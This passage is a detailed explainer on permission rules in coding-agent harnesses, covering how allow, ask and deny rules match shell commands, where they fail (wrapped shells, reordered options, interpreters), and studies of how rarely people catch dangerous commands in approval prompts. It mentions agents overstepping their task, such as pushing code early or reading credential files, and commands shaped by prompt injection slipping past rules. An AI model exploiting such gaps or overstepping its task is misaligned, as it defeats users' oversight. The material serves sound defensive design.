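Too many prompts may also lead users to turn prompts off entirely. Joshi reports that harmless approval requests push people toward the most permissive mode. Joshi saw this only once, so the evidence is weak, but the mechanism is plausible. A user who gives up on exact rules and turns off all prompts is less safe than one who accepted `git commit *` at the start.

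Prefix rules work well when the prefix limits what the command can do. OpenAI recommends prefixes such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and `pnpm run lint`, which starts a project's style checks. It warns against `python` and `curl`. `python` runs whatever program the agent gives it, so a rule for `python *` permits almost as much as a rule allowing any command, and `curl` can send data to any server. OpenAI adds that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its automatic reviewer is meant to guard.

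It's also hard to judge a prefix from the one command that triggered the prompt. Software can try to generalise from a single decision, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in simulations of an earlier system, Janus, a rule that suited one case did not necessarily suit a later one.

Joshi and OpenAI disagree most clearly about commands that leave the sandbox. In Joshi's design, a standing permission to leave the sandbox covers only the identical command. If the agent adds a space or contacts another server, the harness prompts the user again. OpenAI wants Codex to propose command prefixes for these requests and to avoid saving whole commands.

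The install from the npm example shows the drawback of each approach. Under OpenAI's approach, a careless yes could save a rule for `npm install`, which would let an agent in any of the user's projects install any package without a prompt and outside the sandbox. Joshi's approach would save a rule for one named package. That is safe, but an agent seldom needs to install the same package twice, so the rule would rarely prevent a prompt. The user might as well approve each install individually.

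For `gh pr view`, by contrast, a prefix rule works better than an exact one. Codex asks for approval because the command needs the network, and the pull request number differs nearly every time, so an exact rule would save almost no prompts. A prefix rule would save many, and the agent could use it only to read things that the user can already read. Private text could still enter the conversation, but that could also happen if the user approved each request by hand.

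The choice of scope should therefore depend on the subcommand. If any harm it could do, whatever its arguments, is minor or easy to undo, a prefix rule is reasonable, and an exact rule mostly adds prompts. If some arguments would be dangerous, an exact rule makes sense for commands that recur word for word, such as a fixed clean-up command. Publishing needs a fresh approval each time, even when the command is identical, because the first `npm publish` may release a version the user has checked, and the next may release whatever the agent has written since.

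### Finding and withdrawing old grants

Users will sometimes save a rule that is too broad, so they need a way to find it later. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule and the settings file it came from. Users can open it while the agent is working, and changes apply from the agent's next action, so they can fix a bad rule mid-task without stopping the session.

Withdrawing permissions is a little harder in places in the other products. VS Code has one command for changing individual approvals and another for clearing them all. In Copilot CLI, `/reset-allowed-tools` withdraws the permissions the user gave during the session and those saved for the current location. To withdraw permissions from another project, GitHub tells users to edit or delete that project's entry in a configuration file, and warns that editing the file during a session may cause unexpected behaviour. Codex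 reads its saved rules from a text file at startup, so a user who deletes a rule by hand should restart Codex to be sure the rule is gone.

A user who can't find an old grant can still override it by adding a stricter rule. All four products give restrictions priority over permissions when both apply, so a deny rule for `npm publish`, or in VS Code a rule that requires approval, overrides an earlier grant that was too broad. This order is important for safety, and Joshi lists an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny rule among the faults that designers should test for.

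Reviewing a long list of grants is harder than withdrawing one. Months later, a user may see a rule for `gh api` and not know why it's there or whether anything still depends on it. Most people would probably leave it alone. Codex's rule format has optional fields that could help, for a written reason and for example commands that the rule should and shouldn't match. Codex checks the examples when it loads the rule. The agent already supplies a justification when it requests approval, so the harness could save that with the rule, along with the command the user saw and the date. The justification might be mistaken or misleading, but the user would still have something to compare with the grant when deciding whether to keep it.

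## How does a saved rule decide which later commands it covers?

Claude Code, Codex and VS Code each match rules to commands differently, so a saved rule such as `gh pr view` can cover a command in one product but not in another. Most surprises come from ordinary variations in the command, such as an option in an unusual place or a second command on the same line.

### Three ways to match a command

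Claude Code compares text. The rule for this example is `Bash(gh pr view *)`, in which `Bash` names the shell tool and the parentheses hold the pattern. Anthropic describes the comparison in this order:

1. Claude Code splits the line into separate commands.
2. It drops certain launchers from the front of each command. In `timeout 30 npm test`, for example, `timeout` only stops a program that runs for more than 30 seconds, so Claude Code compares `npm test`.
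3. It compares the remaining text with the pattern. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, and the rest of the pattern has to match as written.

A rule without an asterisk covers one exact command. The rule `ls *` covers `ls` and `ls -la`. Without the space, `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files.

Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand, because the words before it limit the rule. A rule such as `git * main`, written to allow `git checkout main`, also covers `git push origin main`, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's guide. Claude Code now warns about allow rules of this kind at startup.

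Codex treats a command as the list of arguments that the operating system would receive and compares it with the rule's pattern, here `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, one position at a time. Because it compares whole arguments, extra spaces make no difference and a rule for `ls` can't match `lsof`. The rule applies if every position in the pattern matches, whatever arguments follow, so even a rule that spells out a whole command also covers that command with more arguments after it. A rule's author can list alternatives for one position. In a post about its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) shows the pattern `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`, which covers both viewing a pull request and listing pull requests.

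Word order matters too. OpenAI's example is `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which displays a pull request from a named repository. The rule for `gh pr view` doesn't cover it, because the third word is `--repo`, not `view`. The rule does cover `gh pr view 7888 --repo openai/codex`, which does the same job.

VS Code checks each command in the line against its patterns. An entry in its settings is either a plain command, which works as a prefix, or a *regular expression* (a notation for describing patterns in text) written between slashes. The entry's value is `true` (run without asking) or `false` (ask). A suitable expression here is `/^gh pr view\b/`, where `^` marks the start of the command and `\b` the end of a word. Expressions can also have optional parts, so `/^gh pr (--repo \S+ )?view\b/` covers the command with or without a repository named in the middle, where `\S+` matches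 any run of characters without a space.

Microsoft needed the same flexibility for its own default rules. According to Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026), VS Code now approves safe Git subcommands even when they follow `-C` and a folder name, which agents use to run Git in another folder. Regular expressions also make it easy to write a rule that is far too broad. Someone who sets `/test/` to `true` to cover test runs also approves `git push origin test-fix`, because the expression matches "test" anywhere in the command.

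The table shows four commands with a rule for `gh pr view` in each product:

| Command | Claude Code `gh pr view *` | Codex `["gh", "pr", "view"]` | VS Code `/^gh pr view\b/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888 --json title` | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| `timeout 30 gh pr view 7888` | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
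| `gh pr view 7888 && npm publish` | First half only | First half only | First half only |

When a rule doesn't cover a command, the harness runs its usual check, which often leads to a prompt if the command needs the network. In Claude Code, the rule `gh pr * view *` would cover commands that put `--repo` before `view`, but it would also cover `gh pr comment 5 --body "please view this"`, which posts a comment. Adding a separate rule, `gh pr --repo openai/codex view *`, is safer and nearly as short.

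If an allow rule misses a harmless command, the user answers one more prompt, but if a deny or ask rule misses a harmful command, the other rules and the permission mode may let it run. Claude Code therefore matches deny and ask rules more broadly than allow rules. A deny rule for `rm *` still applies to `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/`, which sets a variable before deleting a folder. An allow rule ignores such a setting only for variables that Anthropic considers safe. According to Anthropic's change log for Claude Code, deny rules now also match commands started through programs such as `env` or `sudo`.

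The shell that runs a command can stop a rule from matching. In *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows*, xoofee (2026) tried to allow five everyday Git subcommands with the obvious rule, but it never matched. Codex was passing the commands to PowerShell, so the list of arguments began with the path of `powershell.exe` instead of `git`. Two attempts to include PowerShell in the pattern also failed, and only a rule with the full command worked. This was one user's test of one version, but it is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which says that Codex unpacks commands wrapped in `bash`, `zsh` or `sh` and doesn't mention PowerShell in that passage. Claude Code has separate PowerShell rules, which ignore case and treat common aliases such as `gci` and `dir` as the command they stand for.

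### Several commands on one line

Codex, Claude Code and VS Code split a compound command into its parts and check each one. The line runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and the strictest result for any part applies to the whole line. OpenAI gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`, which adds files to the next commit and then tries to erase the disk. If a harness compared a rule's prefix with the whole line, a rule for `git add` would approve this command. Codex checks the two parts separately, and since no rule allows the second, the rule for `git add` can't approve the line.

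In Claude Code, part of a command line can qualify to run without a prompt because an allow rule covers it or because it only reads. A deny or ask rule needs to match only one part to apply to the whole line, even if that part is nested inside another command. `git clean` deletes files that Git isn't tracking. If an ask rule covers `git clean *`, for example, Claude Code also prompts for `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, where the shell runs the inner command first and passes its output to `echo`. It prompts even in auto mode.

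Splitting a line reliably is hard because the shell is a programming language. Codex splits only simple lines, made of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If a line contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection (a symbol such as `>` that sends output to a file), Codex treats it as a single command, `bash -lc`, with the whole script as one long argument. The rule for `gh pr view` therefore covers `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr view 7888 > pr.txt`.

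This caution sometimes produced useless rules. In a February 2026 change that appears in *Agent IDE*, a repository that copies Codex's source code, the developer Dylan Hurd explained that the model GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote complicated scripts and then suggested a prefix that wouldn't have approved them. A user could accept the suggestion and see the same prompt again. Codex now shows a suggested prefix only if it would fully approve the current command. Hurd expected this to make more suggestions too specific, but accepted that in return for a clearer prompt.

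Treating a complicated script as one command is the safe choice for allow rules, but it can make a rule that forbids something fail. A pattern that begins with `git push` doesn't match an argument list that begins with `bash`, so the sandbox has to stop the push by blocking network access.

Claude Code interprets more of the shell's language than Codex does. For a redirection, it checks the command against the command rules and the file against the rules for reading and editing files. An allow rule for `git commit *` thus doesn't let the agent send the output to an arbitrary file. When Claude Code can't parse a line, it prompts the user. For example, a rule for `npm *` doesn't approve `npm test &&`, because nothing follows the final operator. In Manual mode, Claude Code also always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters. It prompts less often than Codex overall, but it depends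 on a larger parser being correct.

Microsoft acknowledges that VS Code's PowerShell and Bash grammars may not find every command in a line. VS Code also uses the Bash grammar for zsh and fish, although their syntax differs in places. If the parser misses a command, VS Code doesn't check it against any rule.

A VS Code rule can also set `matchCommandLine` to test the full command line instead of each part. This suits a fixed line that an agent repeats, but the expression should fix the end of the line as well as the start, or anything could follow. Junie, JetBrains' coding agent, has an *Action Allowlist* that accepts exact commands or regular expressions, and its help pages give a good example, `^\Qgit diff \E\S+$`. The part between `\Q` and `\E` is literal text, `\S+` allows one argument, and `$` marks the end of the line. The expression covers `git diff README.md`, but not a line with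 a space and more text after the file name.

It's sensible to check restrictive rules against both the whole command line and its separate parts. The code editor Zed does this for its built-in protections against deleting critical folders, according to its *Tool Permissions*. If either check matches, Zed blocks the command, so a mistake in splitting the line is less likely to let a deletion through.

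### When rules disagree

A command often matches more than one rule, for instance an allow rule for `git *` and an ask rule for `git push *`. The stricter rule wins, but the products use different names, and VS Code's terminal rules can't refuse a command:

| | Refuse | Ask | Run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `deny` | `ask` | `allow` |
| Codex | `forbidden` | `prompt` | `allow` |
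| VS Code | None | `false` | `true` |

A VS Code user who sets `rm` to `false` gets an approval prompt and can still allow the command. The user needs a hook to block it outright.

Claude Code checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. In the `aws` example, `aws s3 ls` matches the broad deny rule, so Claude Code never reaches the narrow allow rule. This can surprise people, because many expect the more specific rule to win, as it does in some other kinds of software.

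Wildcards would make it difficult to rank rules by how specific they are. For example, `git push *` and `git * main` both match `git push origin main`, but the first specifies the subcommand and the second specifies the branch, so it isn't clear which is narrower. A fixed order avoids this problem and lets a user predict the result without comparing patterns.

Rules can come from the user's own settings, the project's repository and sometimes an employer. In Claude Code, a denial at any level overrides permission at every other level, so even a narrow allow rule in a project's settings file can't make an exception to an employer's ban. A file rule that denies access can have exceptions, but only within the same source. In one settings file, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks the files where developers keep passwords but leaves a harmless sample readable. The same exception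 in a project's file has no effect on a rule from the employer's file.

An author who wants "no `aws` commands except `aws s3 ls`" has two reasonable options in Claude Code. One is to deny only the harmful subcommands, such as `aws s3 rm *`, and let the usual check handle the others. This is easy to read, but it misses harmful subcommands that the author didn't think of. The other is to remove the broad deny rule, because a hook that approves a command can't override a deny or ask rule, and install a hook that blocks every `aws` command except `aws s3 ls`. A hook that blocks a command overrides allow rules, so this works even if someone has allowed `aws *`.

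The order of precedence also affects which allow rules are worth offering. A test in *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)*, a February 2026 change to Codex's source code, checks that Codex doesn't offer to save an allow rule for `cargo build` when the user already has a rule that prompts for `cargo`, the Rust build tool. The new rule could never take effect, and the user would wonder why the prompts continued.

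In Claude Code, when the sandbox's auto-allow setting is on, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if the user has an ask rule for all shell commands, because the sandbox takes the place of that general prompt. A specific ask rule, such as one for `git push *`, still brings up a prompt. Users who want to be asked about particular commands therefore need ask rules that name them.

### Programs that run other programs

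A rule that matches a command's opening words limits what an agent can do only if the program restricts what the remaining words can do. After `git log`, the remaining words select which history to show. After `python -c`, they are Python code to run, and after `docker exec`, which runs something inside a container, they are another command. Anthropic notes that `devbox run *`, which looks like permission to use a project's development environment, also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current folder.

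The right treatment depends on what kind of program comes first:

| Kind of program | Examples | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple launcher | `timeout`, `nice`, `nohup` | The harness ignores it and checks the command behind it |
| Launcher that the harness doesn't ignore | `watch`, `flock` | A prefix rule can't approve it; the user approves each use or writes an exact rule |
| Environment runner | `npx`, `devbox run`, `docker exec` | The author names the inner command too, as in `devbox run npm test` |
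| Interpreter or shell | `python`, `node`, `bash` | The harness doesn't offer to save a rule for it |

Claude Code follows the first three rows. Its list of ignored launchers is fixed, so people with unusual tools need a few extra rules. If users could add a program to the list, every existing allow rule would also permit running things through that program. The exact rules in the second row can't contain a literal asterisk, because Claude Code reads any asterisk in a rule as a wildcard. An author can pre-approve `find build -type f -delete`, but a deletion that contains `'*.tmp'` prompts each time unless a hook approves it.

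Codex follows the last row. The same change to its source code added a list of 46 prefixes that Codex won't offer to save, even if the model proposes them. The list includes Python, Node and other interpreters, the common shells, `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), `env`, and `git` by itself. Bare `git` is on the list because a rule for it would cover `git push` as well as `git log`, and because Git has options that make it start a program the caller names.

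The list compares whole prefixes, so it blocks a proposed rule for `python -c` but allows one that continues with a particular piece of code. This is sensible because the longer rule fixes what Python will run. The list doesn't affect rules that users write by hand or rules that already exist, such as one for `python3` saved before the change. Someone also has to maintain the list. In February 2026 it had no entry for `npx` or `docker exec`, so the user had to notice if the model proposed a rule for either.

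A rule for an interpreter can be narrower if it names a script, for example `python scripts/report.py`. This helps only if the agent can't change the script. npm scripts raise a similar problem. VS Code's January 2026 release approves them by default if the project's `package.json` file lists them, on the grounds that the user has already chosen to trust the project and that VS Code protects that file from the agent's edits. This protection stops the agent from changing which command `npm test` runs, but not from changing the tests themselves.

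Some options let an otherwise limited program start other programs too. VS Code approves the search tool `rg` by default, except with `--pre` and `--hostname-bin`, which make it start another program. It also approves the text editor `sed`, except with certain arguments. Such exceptions take more work than approving or refusing the whole program, and the vendor has to know every option that needs one. The default list in Microsoft's *AI settings reference* requires approval for several other commands regardless of their options, including `curl` and `wget`, which download from the web, and `eval`, which runs whatever text it receives as a command.

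### Limits on a command's arguments

Anthropic's example of a fragile rule is `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, meant to restrict `curl` downloads to one trusted site, GitHub.

The rule covers both too little and too much. It misses many harmless downloads, because an agent may write `https` instead of `http`, or put an option before the address. The space before the asterisk is also an easily overlooked mistake. It is part of the pattern, so the rule covers GitHub's front page but not `curl http://github.com/openai/codex`. Each miss causes another annoying prompt, which may tempt the author to shorten the rule to `curl *`.

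Even when the rule matches, it doesn't guarantee that the data comes only from the approved address. The asterisk covers any further arguments, and `curl` accepts several addresses in one command. A site can also redirect a request to another site. Matching a pattern against the command's text can't detect either case.

A more reliable method is for the harness to parse the address and check its parts. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and `wget` and letting the agent use Claude Code's web-fetching tool with the rule `WebFetch(domain:github.com)`. Claude Code then extracts the host name from the address and compares only that. In these rules, `example.*` covers `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, because the asterisk can't match text containing a dot, whereas in a command rule it can match any text. VS Code's Copilot sessions are stricter still with web fetches. Approval for `https://example.com`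 covers neither `http://example.com` nor any subdomain.

The fetching rule doesn't apply to shell commands, though. An agent allowed to run other programs that use the network can still reach any site, and a deny rule for `curl` matches only the usual ways of calling it. Anthropic therefore recommends also using the sandbox's list of permitted domains when the restriction must be enforced reliably.

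Claude Code applies the same reasoning to its other tools. A deny or ask rule can match a single setting of a tool, such as the model a helper agent uses. An allow rule can't, because one acceptable setting doesn't make the whole request safe.

### Testing a rule

Mistakes in patterns are easy to miss when reading them. Zed's guide includes a starting configuration that it says requires confirmation for `sudo` commands. The expression is `sudo\s+/`, which matches `sudo` only when whitespace and a slash follow, so it doesn't match `sudo apt install jq`. That command would still prompt in the starting configuration, because Zed asks about any terminal command that no rule covers. If a user copied the expression into a configuration that allows everything else, the command would run without a prompt. A longer example on the same page uses `sudo\s`, which works.

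The example commands in a Codex rule work as tests. The `match` field lists commands that the rule should cover, and `not_match` lists commands that it shouldn't, so a mistake shows up before the rule takes effect. A rule that asks about every push might look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "A person checks every push.",
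    match = ["git push", "git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git stash push", "git -C app push"],
)
```

The two commands under `not_match` are there for different reasons. `git stash push` only sets aside unfinished work on the user's own machine, so the rule isn't meant to cover it. `git -C app push` is a real push from another folder that the rule misses. Listing it keeps the next person who reads the file from assuming that the rule catches every push. OpenAI's own example also lists a known gap, `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`.

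To catch a push such as `git -C app push`, the author could add a second rule that prompts for every command beginning `git -C`, but it would also prompt for harmless ones such as `git -C app status`. The rule has to be this broad because a Codex pattern can't skip over an unknown folder name to reach `push`. In VS Code, one regular expression could match the push whatever the folder is called. Under Codex's default preset, the second rule may not be worth adding, since the push needs the network and Codex asks about that.

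OpenAI also provides a checking command, `codex execpolicy check`. It takes one or more rules files and a command to test, and reports the strictest decision, the rules that matched and any reasons written in them. This is the better tool for checking how several rules combine, for example when a team's file and the user's file both have rules for `gh`. Zed has a checker called "Test Your Rules" on each tool's settings page.

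These tests check a pattern against a command the author types in, which may differ from what the harness receives in a real session. In the Windows case, a `match` example of `git commit` would presumably have passed, but the rule failed because the command the harness received began with PowerShell's path. Authors should therefore also ask the agent to run one harmless command of each kind and see whether the prompt appears when it should. A deny rule can be tested safely with a command that would do no damage if it ran, such as a push with the `--dry-run` option.

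A good set of tests for a saved rule includes commands similar to the intended one as well as typical uses. For a rule that allows `gh pr view`, the most informative similar command to test is `gh pr merge`, which changes the shared code. If `gh pr merge` runs without a prompt, the rule's prefix is too short.

### What text rules can't enforce

Anthropic and Microsoft both tell users not to treat text rules as a security boundary. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and advises anyone worried about prompt injection to use the sandbox or run VS Code in a container. In the post about its own use of Codex, OpenAI says the sandbox "defines the technical execution boundary", while OpenAI uses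 rules to let routine commands through and to block dangerous ones or send them for review.

A rule matches only the text of the command the agent wrote, and a program can do many things that don't appear in that text. For example, if a user sets a rule against reading a password file, Claude Code also applies the rule to commands it recognises, such as `cat` with that file's name. It can't apply the rule to a Python script that opens the file itself. The sandbox can block the script because the operating system checks each attempt to open a file.

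A rule that expects a command's usual wording works better against an overeager agent than against a prompt injection. An overeager agent that pushes code too early has no reason to hide it and will probably write `git push`, so an ask rule should catch most such cases. In a prompt injection, an attacker may have influenced the command's wording, so the rule offers much less protection.

Allow rules in Codex need to be especially accurate, because a match lets the command run outside the sandbox. The rules that OpenAI published from its own setup include one for `kubectl`, the tool that manages Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. It allows `kubectl get`, `describe` and `logs` for debugging. None of these commands changes anything, but `kubectl get` can print stored passwords and keys if the developer's account has access to them. A longer pattern that named only the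 harmless kinds of resource would be safer, though it would need an entry for each kind. Restricting the account so that it can't read stored secrets would protect them however the agent wrote the command.

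## Do people catch dangerous commands when asked?

Text rules can't judge whether a command fits what the user wanted, so harnesses leave many of the hard cases to a person. The protection this gives depends on the *catch rate*, the share of dangerous commands that a person or system blocks. It is the *c* in 1 − *a* × *c*, the formula for the share of harmful commands that run. In August 2026 Anthropic published a measured catch rate of 13.6% for people answering approval prompts.

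### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built only for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automatic reviewer on the same commands.

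The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. According to Anthropic, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
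| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that people add little as a second check behind a model. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that got past the model reviewer. A harness that stopped a command whenever either the reviewer or the tester objected would have blocked 943, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would add more if they noticed different things from the model, but the testers blocked a smaller share of the commands it missed (5%) than of the ones it caught (15%).

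Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything at a glance gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. That would explain part of the drop.

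### Do the numbers hold outside the study?

The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer working on a real project probably pays more attention. Research on browser warnings supports this. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 laboratory study in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website, some with their own passwords and others playing a role with fake ones. Overall, 53% ignored the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through.

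Dangerous commands are probably even rarer in ordinary work than in the experiment, where every tester encountered one. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless commands has less reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it makes the reviewer and published the experiment in an article explaining why the reviewer was becoming the default. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which reduces the risk of bias, but the article describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous" and doesn't list them. The choice of commands could make a large difference to both scores. The experiment also counted only misses, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported a 0.4% false positive rate for the reviewer in a separate test on its own staff's commands.

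The comparison is also with the average tester. In its earlier post about auto mode, Anthropic conceded that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the main conclusion and said confirmation fatigue is real. He noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

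Given these objections, 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular developer, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. If developers on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still well short of 89%.

### People do better when they expect danger

Three other studies from 2026 found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day in which 7 of 18 actions were overreach. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs of a browser game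 in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.

| Study | Who decided | How common danger was | Share of dangerous requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers doing a coding task | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | People who had to approve every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
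| scalex.dev | Players of the game | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

Two differences could explain most of the gap. Dangerous requests were common in the other three studies, so refusing was often the right answer. Participants in those studies also had only to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were coding and the prompts interrupted them. Real work resembles Anthropic's setting in both respects. None of the studies varied how common dangerous requests were while keeping everything else the same, so the table can't separate the two explanations.

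How well people catch dangerous requests clearly doesn't depend only on how often they see them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw dangerous requests most often and still did worse than the game's players. Two thirds of the unsafe requests shown to the volunteers looked harmless in isolation and broke the user's instructions only because of something the agent had done earlier, which the conventional prompt didn't show.

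The game also provides the most detailed data on which commands people miss. Players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, and 35.0% of those that overstepped the agent's task, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the user's keys for Amazon's cloud. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent its output to an outside server. The game had three such scripts with ordinary names, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that leaked data or ran untrusted code.

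Many players who caught the threats did so by refusing too many commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. They lost points for blocking safe commands in the game. In real work, a user who refuses that often will soon get tired of the agent or the prompts. The game's creator warns that it was short, put players under time pressure and was not an academic study.

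### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code; the earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. That may well be true, but you can't tell from the approval rate, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too.

In an invented example, two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are dangerous. The first reads every prompt and refuses all 5 dangerous commands, along with 25 harmless ones she doesn't want. The second hardly reads them. He refuses 1 dangerous command and 29 harmless ones, mostly because the agent is taking too long or doing something he didn't ask for. Both users approve 97% of their prompts, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second 20%. When dangerous commands are this rare, the approval rate depends almost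 entirely on how often people refuse harmless ones.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests, which shows that people do push back when they have an opinion. But a plan covers a whole piece of work, and users have many ordinary reasons to want a different one. Once they have accepted a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable.

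A study of phone permissions shows that high approval rates can reflect real consent. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks on their own phones and questioned them just after they had allowed or denied an app's request (*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, 2017). Participants accepted 84% of requests and said they were comfortable with 90% of those decisions. Many had considered whether the app should need the permission. But at the end of the study, when the researchers asked about some of the decisions, participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of them.

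An approval rate also depends on whether the software remembers earlier approvals. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one website after a security warning but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox remembered such exceptions, so it would record one refusal and one approval, a rate of 50%. Chrome asked every time, so the rate would be 90%. In Claude Code, each "don't ask again" likewise removes later prompts that the user would have approved. Two equally attentive users can therefore have quite different approval rates because one has saved more rules.

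The experiment is more informative than the usage figures because it used commands that were known to be dangerous, so each approval was a mistake.

### Earlier research on warnings

Researchers studied similar prompts for years before coding agents existed. Early versions of Android listed the permissions an app requested when the user installed it. In 2012 *Android Permissions* reported a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 more. In both, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android later switched to asking about each permission when an app first needed it, the design that Bonné and colleagues studied.

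Laboratory studies of browser warnings had equally poor results. In 2009, 90% of participants using Internet Explorer 7 clicked through a warning on their bank's website, and all of them did so on a library's website. Akhawe and Felt then studied more than 25 million warnings shown in people's own Chrome and Firefox browsers in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). They clicked through 33.0% of SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity, in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. A Microsoft employee had reported that fewer than 5% of users clicked through Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads.

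Part of the difference probably comes from how often each type of warning is correct. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings was almost never wrong. SSL warnings often come from a badly configured server, and users who click through usually suffer no harm. Approval prompts for agents are more like SSL warnings. They appear when a command needs permission, whether or not anything suggests an attack, so nearly all of them are false alarms.

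Chrome's data on SSL warnings also suggest fatigue. Users clicked through 81.8% of the warnings for the most common type of error but only 57.4% of those for expired certificates, and they decided faster on the common type. Google's redesign of the warning raised the share of users who heeded it from 37% to 62%.

Psychologists call the underlying process *habituation*, a weaker response to a repeated stimulus. People form a mental model of a warning, and the brain automatically compares the next warning with it. If the two look alike, the new one gets less attention, even if its content has changed. In one earlier experiment, participants saw the same dialog many times, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed.

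In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied how people get used to warnings over longer periods. They measured brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week and found that attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people who saw permission warnings while installing phone apps heeded them less and less, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for instance with a different colour or a small animation.

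Coding agents are a harder case than browsers or phones. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its prompts, while Vance and colleagues note that ordinary users rarely see security warnings. Technical skill may not help much. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users and people who ran early test versions of browsers, who probably had more technical skill than average, often bypassed warnings more than other users did.

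Every approval in the 2026 experiment was of a dangerous command, whereas the field study of browsers could count how many people went past an SSL warning but not how many of them were in danger. The experiment also compared people with an alternative reviewer on the same commands. Earlier work on habituation showed that attention falls with repetition, but people caught only 17% of the dangerous commands at the start of a session, so fatigue from that session can't explain most of the misses.

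### How practitioners say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how software practitioners handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 agent users, 12 of whom used Claude Code, and built a survey from the interviews. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. When asked what they look at, 31.8% said they check the file named in the request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Neither habit would expose a dangerous script run by a command like `npm run analyze`, which names no file and looks routine.

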